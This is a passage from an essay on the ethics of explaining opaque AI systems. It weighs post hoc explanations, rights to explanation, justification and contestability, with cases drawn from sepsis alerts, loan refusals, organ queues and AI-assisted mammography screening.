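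Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation does not have to reproduce a model's calculations to be useful. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. A doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much to rely on it.

This is a good answer to Rudin's objection, which assumes that an explanation must cover the whole model. In the two-feature model, this patient's score would fall from 60% to 20% without the high lactate reading, and that is exactly true even though it describes only one patient. But this doesn't answer Ghassemi and colleagues well, because a doctor can predict perfectly how a model will behave and still not know whether its output is right.

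Hatherley and colleagues also argue that heat maps can improve the accuracy of clinicians who work with AI, citing the chest X-ray experiment. Accuracy did improve in that experiment, but they attribute the gain partly to clinicians overruling more of the wrong outputs. With heat maps, the factory workers overruled more wrong outputs, but the radiologists overruled fewer. The experiment therefore supports using heat maps for chest X-rays, but not the claim that they helped radiologists tell right outputs from wrong ones.

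Hatherley and colleagues respond to the criticism that AI explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence by arguing that human explanations have the same faults. That comparison does little to help a hospital decide whether to add explanations to an AI system it already has, because the alternative is the same system without them. Their practical suggestions are more helpful. A hospital could make clinicians record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before they see the output and its explanation. It could also tell clinicians how the developers built and tested the system, which gives them reasons to rely on it that a heat map cannot.

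Both sides can accept that post hoc explanations help with some tasks and not others. The critics' warning applies whenever an explanation makes a person more confident in an output without giving them new evidence that it is correct.

### Whether explanations make outputs cheaper to check

One hypothesis is that explanations help by making an output easier to check. Mishra and colleagues attribute a version of this to Fok and Weld, who suggest that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer.

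Whether a check is worth doing depends on how much time it takes. Suppose an inspection system is wrong about one board in ten, and each uncorrected error causes an hour of extra work later. A check that catches every error saves an average of six minutes per board, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. An explanation that cuts the time from ten minutes to two gives the inspector a reason to check boards she would otherwise have accepted unchecked.

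In the factory experiment, the heat maps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. This check takes little expertise, and people recruited online improved by almost as much as the factory workers (6.3 points compared with 7.7). The workers took about five seconds per image with or without a heat map, so the heat maps improved their performance without saving time.

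Chest X-rays are harder to check because a radiologist can look at a highlighted area and still be unsure whether the shadow is a lesion. The AI system also missed two of the seven lesions. A heat map makes false alarms easier to check, but when the system finds nothing, the map may not show her where the missed lesion is, and she may still have to search the whole image.

In the used-car study, the explanations described how the system had reached its judgement but added no evidence about the car. As the hypothesis predicts, participants did not catch more errors. Explanations can also make people worse at checking. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, possibly because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

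The radiologist trial fits the hypothesis less well. Step-by-step reasoning can point radiologists to findings to look for in the scan, so it should have helped them reject wrong diagnoses. But they did not reject noticeably more wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with a diagnosis alone. The text may have been too persuasive, or the findings may have been as hard to judge as the diagnosis, but there were too few wrong diagnoses to tell.

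The hypothesis therefore explains much of the pattern, but these comparisons are a weak test of it because the experiments differed in their participants, AI systems and explanations as well as in how easy the outputs were to check. A better test would vary only how easy the outputs are to check. In the meantime, a hospital considering an explanation tool can ask what evidence a clinician would look at after reading the explanation, and whether she could tell from that evidence that the output was wrong.

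### Outputs that nobody can verify

Robbins goes further and argues that current post hoc explanations never have ethical value. The argument depends on whether people can verify an output independently:

1. If people can verify an output, they do not need an explanation to control its consequences. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, whatever the model relied on.
2. If people cannot verify an output, they need to evaluate the considerations behind it. When software calls someone the best candidate for a job, there is no test that settles the matter, and a hiring committee has to argue about which qualities should count.
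3. Current post hoc explanations cannot reliably reveal those considerations, because they translate patterns that people have no words for, and nobody can compare the translation with the original.
4. Therefore, post hoc explanations have no ethical value in either case.

Robbins still accepts that explanations can prompt useful research. A chess player can likewise learn from an account of why a program chose a surprising move. The explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful in either case, since researchers and players can test the idea themselves.

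The first premise distinguishes only between outputs people can verify and outputs they can't, and leaves out how much effort verification takes. Anyone with enough time can check whether a circuit board has a missing component, but workers who saw only the AI score missed 18% of the defects, while those who also had heat maps missed 7%. Robbins lists safety among the values an explanation could serve, and finding more faulty products can improve safety. An explanation can therefore have ethical value even when people can verify the output, if they would otherwise check it badly or not at all.

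A physician can verify a sepsis prediction only after it is no longer useful, but if an explanation points to a doubtful laboratory result, she can check that result immediately.

The third premise is also too strong. People can test an explanation even if they can't read the network's internal patterns. If a candidate's rank rises when the employer removes a two-year employment gap from her record, the employer knows that the gap counted against her and can discuss whether it should have.

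Robbins is right that this does not rule out that the software relies on something worse, such as a combination of harmless-looking features that acts as a proxy for race. If an explanation includes an unacceptable reason and a test confirms that the software relied on it, the committee has grounds to reject the ranking. But the committee still does not know whether the ranking is fair, or whether it has found the best candidate, when every listed reason looks acceptable.

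## What is owed to people affected by a decision

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a neural network and makes fewer mistakes. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the officers refused 100 who would have repaid, while the network refuses only 60. If the officers would have approved 20 of those 60, the change has helped 60 applicants and harmed 20. The overall improvement is a good reason to use the network, but not a reason for those 20 to accept their refusals as final.

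People can also object to an algorithm that is nearly always right. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, imagine a patient who is told that nobody can say exactly why she is ineligible for chemotherapy, but that the algorithm is rarely wrong. They think this can be unjust. For example, the algorithm may have considered only whether treatment would prolong her life, and not whether it might improve the time she had left. The hospital could find that fault without explaining any single output, because the fault is in what the hospital set the algorithm to predict.

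Philosophers who think accuracy is not enough disagree about what else is needed. Some think the affected person is owed an explanation, some think the public is, and others think what matters is a good justification.

### The right to explanation

In Washington, D.C., the school system used a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue for a moral right to explanation. It rests on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, adjust to their rules, and get mistakes corrected:

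1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution that has power over their prospects.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The argument also applies to institutions that use no algorithms, such as the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which never tells the accused man what he is charged with.

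Vredenburgh argues that people can need an explanation even when they can get evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh says most people with the same evidence would not have known it mattered unless the employer had said why it considered the test relevant to the job.

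The harder problem is that a simple explanation may be too vague to help anyone, while a tailored one may cost too much to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their general rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help for people who need it. People would also learn what generally leads to a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. None of this would require tracing how the system reached each decision.

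Knowing the general rules a system follows can be enough to expose a serious mistake. The Australian government's algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was entitled to benefits.

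But that algorithm followed a rule that people could state. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it and testing how often the two agree. Suppose they agree about 95% of loan applicants. The other 5% would receive an explanation based on a rule that would have decided their cases differently. Closer agreement would leave fewer applicants in that position, but it would also give the bank less reason to use the network. If the two always agreed, the bank could use the simpler model instead.

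### Planning one's own life

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes a narrower argument, which one can set out as follows:

1. Autonomy requires people to be able to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences.
2. When a life-changing decision is in someone else's hands, people can do this only if they know what the decision depends on.
3. Opaque algorithms do not provide this knowledge, because they give no explanation of what caused their outputs.
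4. Therefore, using opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions can undermine people's autonomy.

A woman whose bank has twice refused her a mortgage may not know whether to pay off her credit card, stay in her job or look for a cheaper house. She could spend years on the wrong one. This would be a loss even if both refusals were correct, and the bank's accuracy figures would not measure it.

However, the bank could rerun its network with a smaller credit card debt and tell her what to change, without understanding how the network works. This objection limits Vaassen's conclusion but doesn't defeat the argument. The threat to her autonomy comes from not being told what would change the output. A model that anyone can read would be no better for her if it relied mainly on her age, which she can't change.

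The argument is also weaker when the person has no later decision to prepare for. For example, a patient with suspected sepsis needs the right treatment immediately and has little use for advice on getting a different score next time.

### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. To govern, in Lazar's sense, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Government agencies do this when they use algorithms to allocate welfare, and so do social media companies when they police speech. The argument is:

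1. People who govern others in high-stakes matters must do so in the right way and with the right to do so, as well as for good ends.
2. They meet these standards only if the people they govern can find out whether they do.
3. People can find this out only if those in power can explain how decisions are made and by whom.
4. Therefore, those who govern by means of algorithms must be able to explain them.

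Lazar illustrates the second premise, the most distinctive one, with an imagined town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up litter she did not drop. He cannot prove his appointment, and she cannot check it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

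Decision-makers need authority even when their decisions have good results. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar holds that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify governing power and that the authority to govern must come from the community through democratic procedures. If an algorithm reaches a justified decision in an illegitimate way, everyone else has a complaint even though the person it concerns may not.

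The argument is weakest where it moves from the need to check decisions to the need to explain them. Voters can satisfy themselves that an election was fair without knowing how the counting machines work, as long as rival parties can recount the ballots. Independent auditors might provide similar assurance about an algorithm. Lazar partly accepts this, since the explanation can be about the system as a whole and only has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether power is being used legitimately. But according to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar also wants institutions to show that a system's training data are appropriate evidence, that it is robust and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Auditors can test robustness from the system's outputs, but they can't tell from those outputs whether its reasons were right.

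How far the argument applies to private companies depends on how much power they have. A small lender hardly governs anyone, because a rejected applicant can try another bank. A credit agency whose score decides loan applications at nearly every bank comes much closer to governing people.

### Public reason and medical AI

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure bases a similar requirement on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise power over citizens must justify it with reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. Maclure's argument runs roughly as follows:

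1. People are owed public reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests.
2. An organisation cannot give such reasons if it cannot explain how its AI system reached the decision.
3. Therefore, AI systems that make or inform such decisions must be explainable.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this argument fails for medical AI on either of two readings. If it means that doctors must know how a system reached its output, it faces the usual objections to explainability requirements, including that opaque tools are often more accurate and that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque. If it means that the state must give public reasons for allowing a system to be used, regulators can do so by publishing test results and explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The state must give such reasons for any drug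 or device, so this reading does not support a special requirement for AI to be explainable.

Da Silva's reply works well for a tool like a sepsis alert, but it is less complete when a hospital uses a system to choose between patients. Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed, and the hospital gives it to the one with the better predicted chance of survival. The regulator's approval may show that the predictions are accurate, but not that chance of survival should decide who gets the bed. The hospital owes the other patient a reason for that choice. It can give one without explaining the network, provided people chose the principle and the network only made the prediction.

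### Considering the person properly

The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl start with how decisions are made. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, both epistemic and practical, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which counts heavily against opaque systems. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote 2026) groups this view with others that hold that informed self-advocacy is not enough to establish a right to explanation and that something more basic is needed.

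Suppose a loan applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital. An officer who sees only the network's score cannot tell whether it reflects her hospital stay, or whether the missed payments affected it at all. If he refuses the loan because of the score, he has arguably failed to consider her properly, even if he writes her a thoughtful letter afterwards.

But some fair procedures do not consider people individually. A licensing office refuses every 15-year-old a driving licence without assessing each one's maturity, and few people would say this wrongs them. Lawmakers considered maturity when they set the age limit. A bank could likewise say that it considered applicants when it chose the network's inputs and the outcome to predict. This only partly answers the worry, because training set the weights and nobody at the bank decided how much two missed payments should count.

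### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation describes what caused an output, and a justification gives the reasons that make a decision right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the blood service will test his blood. His wish to be tested explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

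On one view, people affected by algorithms are mainly owed justifications, and they can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. A model is justifiable in this sense if its use has a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification, given how it distributes expected benefits and harms. On this view, assessing the justification is like hearing an appeal, where American judges generally assess the reasons a trial judge gave and do not investigate what really moved the judge.

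In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept an exception for a judge who took a bribe. A bribed judge could still write a well-reasoned opinion, but some causes make a decision unacceptable however good the stated reasons are. If a bank's network refused a woman because of her ethnicity, a sensible letter about her income would not make the refusal acceptable. A justification therefore needs at least enough explanation to rule out such causes.

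### A place in the queue for a kidney

Babic and colleagues apply their proposal to Tom, who asks why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney. He needs to hear how the hospital weighed his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life against those of other patients. He also needs to hear that his race and religion played no part. A list of the features that most influenced his score would not tell him whether his place was fair.

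They then describe a case they find hard to justify. Of the 100 patients in the queue, the 50 Black patients are aged 20 to 30 and in good health, while the 50 white patients are aged 50 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm puts every white patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th.

However, this split would result from either a rule that put the sickest patients first or one that put white patients first. Babic and colleagues also consider that the order might be random. But with 100 patients, the chance that a random order would put all 50 white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so nobody should believe that without strong evidence. Whether Tom's place is justified depends on which rule produced it, and neither the order itself nor a persuasive argument written afterwards can show which rule that was.

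In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. This may be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but probably not if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out, the hospital has to investigate what is causing the difference, although it may not have to examine the model's inner workings.

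They also describe a fully transparent queue algorithm that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm does not always lead people to trust it. But anyone who could read the algorithm would find the absurd rule and remove it. To find the same rule in an opaque model, someone would have to think of comparing red sports car drivers with everyone else.

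Justification and explanation serve different purposes in organ allocation. People should choose and defend the principles for ordering the queue. An opaque model that the hospital has tested could still supply a prediction, such as the chance that a transplant will succeed. But if an opaque model sets the queue positions directly, the hospital cannot say which principle determines the order, so it has no definite principle to defend.

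### Justifying the refusal of a loan

A bank can sometimes justify refusing a loan without explaining how its neural network works. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 14% risk of default, and about 14% of past borrowers with this score defaulted. The bank earns €800 if she repays and loses €6,000 if she does not. On average, it would earn €688 (86% of €800) and lose €840 (14% of €6,000), a net loss of €152. If her risk were 10%, the bank would gain €120 on average.

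The applicant's risk score gives the bank a reason to refuse the loan, and other people can check the arithmetic. That would satisfy someone who only wanted to know that the refusal was not arbitrary. But the same reason applies to everyone with her score. She will probably repay, and the bank has told her nothing about herself that she could dispute. If the bank calculated her risk from someone else's debts, the justification would fail and she would have no way of knowing.

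Individual justifications can also hide an unfair pattern. Suppose the bank refuses one applicant because her income is below €35,000 but approves another who earns €32,000 and is similar in every other relevant way. A minimum of €35,000 may be reasonable, and so may one of €30,000, so the unfairness appears only when somebody compares the two cases. An institution that relies on justifications therefore has to check them against one another.

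### Reasons composed afterwards

Babic and colleagues accept that institutions usually write justifications after the decision, but still see benefits in them. A justification commits the institution to a claim that others can criticise, and looking for reasons gives people a chance to stop and think. Giving reasons can also show respect for someone whose needs the institution will not meet. Babic and colleagues acknowledge the danger that justifications may become a way to keep people quiet.

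Whether a justification is more than a rationalisation depends largely on whether the search for it could have changed the decision. If a loan officer reviews each refusal and approves the loan when he finds no good reason to refuse it, the reason in his letter comes from a real review. If the bank instead always sends the most plausible reason available, the letter shows only that somebody could think of one. The bank's records can help distinguish these cases, because a review that never reverses a decision is suspect unless the original decisions were almost perfect.

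The explanation should also be honest. The officer can truthfully write that the network flagged the application and that he then found the applicant's debts too high for the loan. If he writes that the network refused her because of her debts, he is making a claim about how it works that he may be unable to support. She might then pay off the debts and find that it makes no difference.

Muralidharan and colleagues would let software write the justification. They base this idea on a program that classifies a bird as a Western Grebe and then generates an explanation that it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. A medical version would pair an opaque model with a second one that generates medical reasons for the first model's outputs. If those reasons made no sense, the doctor would have evidence that the opaque model had gone wrong. Babic and colleagues think people should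 generally write justifications themselves, because choosing between values requires moral judgement. Savulescu co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement may reflect a change of view or a difference between medical and moral reasons.

The medical version depends on doctors being able to tell good reasons from bad ones. That is doubtful, because in the trial with radiologists, step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help them reject wrong diagnoses. Muralidharan and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Because medical knowledge is incomplete, a doctor who ignored every recommendation without a known rationale would sometimes reject the best treatment. They still value medical understanding for more than its effect on accuracy in familiar cases, since it helps doctors cope with the unexpected.

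A doctor could also let the patient choose between the treatment the doctor can justify and the one a more reliable algorithm recommends. This respects the patient's wishes, but it can't work if the patient is unconscious or if a hospital must decide which of two people to treat. Many patients would also find it hard to judge how much to trust the algorithm.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

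An applicant refused a loan may want to know whether the bank should be using the network at all, what she could do to get one next time, or whether she can have this refusal overturned. Huang and Grote call these purposes justification, recourse and contestability. They use "justification" for the system as a whole, while Babic and colleagues also apply it to single decisions.

The bank and its developers are responsible for justifying the system, because an ordinary applicant cannot validate a statistical model. They need to show that it predicts repayment well for different groups of applicants, that its inputs are acceptable and that its target is the right one. They can do most of this for an opaque model by testing it, although it is harder to show that the model does not rely on a hidden proxy for race.

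For recourse, the applicant needs to know what she could change to be approved if she applies again. A counterfactual explanation can identify such a change, but it may ignore how one feature affects another. Suppose the bank tells her that she would have qualified with €300 more income a month. She moves to a better-paid job, which cuts her time with her current employer from six years to zero, and the network rejects her again. The bank's statement was true if everything else stayed the same, but it was poor advice. Retraining the network could also make the advice out of date, unless the bank promises to honour it for a set period.

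Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove that the decision was wrong, for the institution to have to review the case. They assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score.

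Advice about recourse, which tells people what they could change to get a different decision, is often useless for contesting the decision. The best grounds for a challenge may be features that a person cannot change, such as her race. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. A woman who was refused a loan might have qualified with one fewer missed payment, and she might also have qualified if she were white. A bank that wants to avoid trouble could tell her only about the missed payment.

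A rejected applicant cannot simply ask the bank for every counterfactual that might reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. The bank would therefore have to test combinations of changes. There are 7 possible combinations for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

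A model can also use acceptable features and still be wrong about someone. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates a vegan as at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual about his diet to argue that the usual pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

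To catch a simple error, an applicant mostly needs to see her data. Suppose a bank refuses mortgages to people whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income. An applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 towards her debts, which is 30%, but the bank calculates 43% because its record still includes a €400-a-month car loan that she has paid off. She can work out that something is wrong if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have led to approval, but she may never find out if it tells her that she would have qualified for a smaller mortgage. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler solution of asking applicants to confirm their records.

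For harder cases, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then have asked whether a higher personality score would have got him an interview. The limit is needed because people could otherwise use their queries to reconstruct the model or extract private data. Case workers also cost money, and people who know more about the model may learn to game it. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable.

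| Purpose | What the refused applicant needs | Can an opaque model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the system | Assurance that the model is accurate, treats groups fairly and has an appropriate target | Mostly, through testing and independent checks |
| Recourse | A change she can make that will lead to approval | Often, if the bank accounts for side effects and keeps its promise |
| Contestability | Her record, a way to test suspected reasons and someone who can reopen the case | For errors in the record, yes; for hidden discrimination or a pattern that doesn't fit her, only in part |

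### Disclosure about the whole system

If individual explanations are costly or unreliable, institutions could instead publish what a system is for, how often it is wrong and how people oversee it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about whether people recognise an institution's power as rightful, which accurate decisions do not guarantee. Where explaining every decision is not feasible, Abiri recommends stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The letters and reviews still concern individual cases, so the proposal only partly replaces individual reasons.

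Publishing a system's goal can reveal faults that an individual explanation would miss. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs to measure health needs. A patient might receive an accurate account of why a model predicted low costs for her without realising that it was measuring the wrong thing. If the hospital states that the model predicts costs, outsiders can object that people who need care do not always receive it.

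Error rates are useful too, but they can be hard to measure. A bank can count the borrowers who default, but it does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay. Otherwise, the published error rate will mostly cover the people who got loans, even though the people who were refused have more reason to complain.

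Oversight records should show how many people challenged a decision, how long they waited and how often they won. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 appeal and 20 of them succeed. The 40% success rate shows that appeals can work, but the bank still doesn't know how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong. If it reviews 100 of those at random and finds 8 mistakes, it can estimate that about 76 of the 950 were wrong. It then has a reason to look for the people it wrongly refused instead of waiting for them to appeal.

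Disclosure of this kind could meet much of Lazar's demand, which is mainly that the public be able to judge the system as a whole. It could also supply the public reasons that Da Silva thinks regulators owe. It addresses Vredenburgh's and Vaassen's concerns less well, because an applicant who knows that 8% of refusals are mistaken still does not know whether hers is one of them or what to do next. The woman with the old car loan needs the bank to show her its record of her debts and correct it.

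## When an opaque system may be used

If a principle calls for explanations that a hospital's model cannot provide, what the hospital should do depends on how strictly one reads the principle. One can read it as a prohibition on using the model, as a reason against using it that other reasons can outweigh, or as a means to ends, such as safety, that the hospital might reach another way.

If an explainability requirement prohibits every system that fails it, Duke has to switch off its sepsis alert, Sepsis Watch, because nobody can tell the physician why a patient's score is high. If the estimate for COMPOSER, a sepsis alert in San Diego, is right and other hospitals could match it, going without such an alert would mean about 19 more deaths for every 1,000 sepsis patients. A prohibition does have the advantage that nobody has to trust a hospital to decide whether its own use of an opaque model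 is justified, which matters if the hospital has just paid for the model. A prohibition is also easier to accept in lending, where lost accuracy mostly costs the lender money, and American credit law already comes close to one.

If the principle gives a reason that others can outweigh, Duke may keep the alert as long as it does enough good, but the missing explanation is still a reason against using it. Someone who misses a promised meeting with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital acts rightly but still owes the friend an apology. Similarly, Duke should tell patients about the alert, keep looking for an interpretable model that performs as well, and avoid using the opaque one where the benefit is slight.

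If explanations are only a means, the hospital can try to serve each of their purposes another way. The physician can examine the patient to catch a false alarm. Developers can train an interpretable model on the same records and read it to find patterns like the one about asthma. The patient can hear about her lactate and blood pressure. The hospital still needs an explanation, or a better substitute, for any purpose these measures fail to serve, but it owes nothing more.

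This last reading fits the sepsis alert, because the physician can usually find reasons for treatment at the bedside. It fits a refused loan less well, because a bank that follows its network's score has no equivalent of the physical examination, and its only reasons for refusing a particular applicant may be inside the model.

### Comparing whole arrangements

Unless the principle is a prohibition, the hospital has to compare the opaque model with the alternatives. Comparing only how many cases each model detects can mislead, because clinicians do not act on every alarm. Suppose 200 patients have a serious infection, and an opaque model flags 180 of them while an interpretable model flags 160. If clinicians dismiss 15% of the opaque model's true alarms because they cannot see the reasons for them, and only 5% of the interpretable model's, they act on 153 true alarms from the opaque model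 and 152 from the interpretable one. If they dismissed 16% of the opaque model's true alarms, they would act on about 151, fewer than with the interpretable model.

False alarms matter too. Suppose each model also flags 490 uninfected patients. Clinicians treat half of them when the model is opaque, but only 30% when it is interpretable, because they can see that some of the flags rest on mistaken reasons.

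The hospital could also keep the opaque model and change what happens after an alarm. Suppose every alarm triggers a blood test, and clinicians treat everyone whose result is abnormal. The test is abnormal in 90% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected ones, and its errors are unrelated to the model's.

| Out of 10,000 patients, 200 infected | Opaque model, clinician decides | Interpretable model, clinician decides | Opaque model, blood test decides |
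|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients flagged | 180 | 160 | 180 |
| Infected patients treated after an alarm | 153 | 152 | 162 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 245 | 147 | 98 |

The blood test gives the best results here, although it requires 670 tests and a wait for each result. The table leaves out the patients the models miss, 20 with the opaque model and 40 with the interpretable one. If clinicians notice half of them anyway, the numbers of infected patients treated become 163, 172 and 172, and the interpretable model is clearly better than the opaque model in the same role. However, the extra patients that the opaque model flags may be the hardest for clinicians to spot, in which case clinicians would notice fewer than half of the 40.

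The models' sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to which arrangement is better. The hospital needs to test each arrangement with its own staff, and a difference of one patient, like that between 153 and 152, would be too small to show which is better. If two arrangements seem to do equally well, the hospital should choose the one with the interpretable model, because its errors are easier to find.

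### Explaining the decision without the model

Buijsman also thinks that the model's role matters more than its accuracy. The proposal is roughly this:

1. When a system's output has the same content as the final decision, people often follow it or ignore it at the wrong times.
2. Mistakes are also harder to correct afterwards, because neither the person affected nor the developers can identify the faulty reasoning.
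3. These problems largely disappear if people can explain the final decision without referring to the system.
4. Therefore, institutions have a strong reason to give opaque AI only those roles that leave people able to explain the final decision without it.

This is a reason to redesign the arrangement rather than ban the system. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results in its usual role, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. The arguments from autonomy and legitimacy would remain.

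Under this proposal, the Duke alert is acceptable if a flag prompts the physician to examine the patient and she bases treatment on what she finds, but it is a problem if she orders antibiotics whenever the card turns red.

A physician who would never have ordered antibiotics without the red card can still explain the order in a note that mentions only the patient's lactate. The proposal therefore works only if her other evidence is good enough to support the decision by itself. Buijsman seems to intend this, since in the favoured cases people reach the decisions independently.

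### Suggesting tests for sepsis

The first case is SepsisLab, a prototype that recommends laboratory tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by interviewing six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model and had all come to ignore it. An emergency physician said her department would usually diagnose sepsis three to four hours later if it relied on the model. The software listed how much each factor contributed to a score, but the list was so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. Several wanted help earlier, in deciding which tests to order.

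SepsisLab uses a neural network that can calculate a risk score even when many test results are missing. It repeatedly fills the gaps with plausible values and measures how much the score varies. It then estimates how much each missing test would reduce that variation. Suppose a patient's score ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the unknown results. If knowing her lactate would narrow the range to 15 percentage points and her platelet count would narrow it only to 40 points, the software ranks lactate higher. The physician can click on a test to preview its likely effect before ordering it.

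Zhang and colleagues tried the method on stored hospital records. Without any laboratory results, the network scored 0.79 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding back the 9.6% of results that the software selected raised this to 0.89, compared with 0.90 when all results were included. The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on ten patients' records and liked it, but this work has not shown that it improves diagnoses or saves lives.

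Buijsman says the system gives no direct recommendation on whether a patient has sepsis. But the prototype also displays a sepsis risk score, with a forecast for the next four hours, in a format that Zhang and colleagues deliberately matched to Epic's. The score may influence a physician before any test results come back. To fit Buijsman's description, a hospital would have to hide the score and show only the tests.

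Even then, the suggestions would steer the diagnosis. One clinician told the researchers that if the model recommended tests, the response would be "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Suppose a patient's fast pulse and rapid breathing come from a blood clot in her lung. The software recommends lactate and a white cell count because they would make its sepsis score more precise. Both come back slightly raised, and the physician diagnoses sepsis. The physician can explain every step without mentioning the AI, but never ordered the scan that would have shown the clot.

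The arrangement still has some value, because a colleague who reads the chart can ask why there was no scan, which is much easier to answer than why a network produced a score of 70%. Guidelines and other physicians also influence a physician's choices. But the defence depends on physicians still being able to choose tests for themselves, which Buijsman acknowledges is an assumption. The hospital could protect this ability by having the physician list the tests she wants before she sees the software's suggestions.

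### Independent reading of mammograms

The evidence is much better for Buijsman's second case, breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that added AI software as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The two radiologists and the software each read the mammograms without access to the others' results.

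Buijsman writes that a flag from either the radiologist or the software led to a referral for further testing. In fact there was another step. If any reader flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every mammogram had three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of first readers would have led to:

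| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When the software replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found 11 more cancers and led to 73 fewer recalls. For every 100,000 women screened, the change would also save 100,000 readings but require about 1,560 more discussions. Judging by the figures, one radiologist and the software found 19 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, but missed 8 that the second radiologist had flagged, which gives the net gain of 11.

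The trial could not count the cancers that all three readers missed, because only women with suspicious results had further tests. It also took place at one hospital with experienced radiologists and left out women with breast implants, for whom nobody had validated the software.

Some women were recalled although only the software had flagged their mammograms. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, analysed these cases in a slightly smaller group from the same trial. Of the 1,886 women flagged only by the software, radiologists recalled 86 after discussion, and 19 of those had cancer. Of the 1,858 flagged only by one radiologist, 263 were recalled, and 9 of those had cancer.

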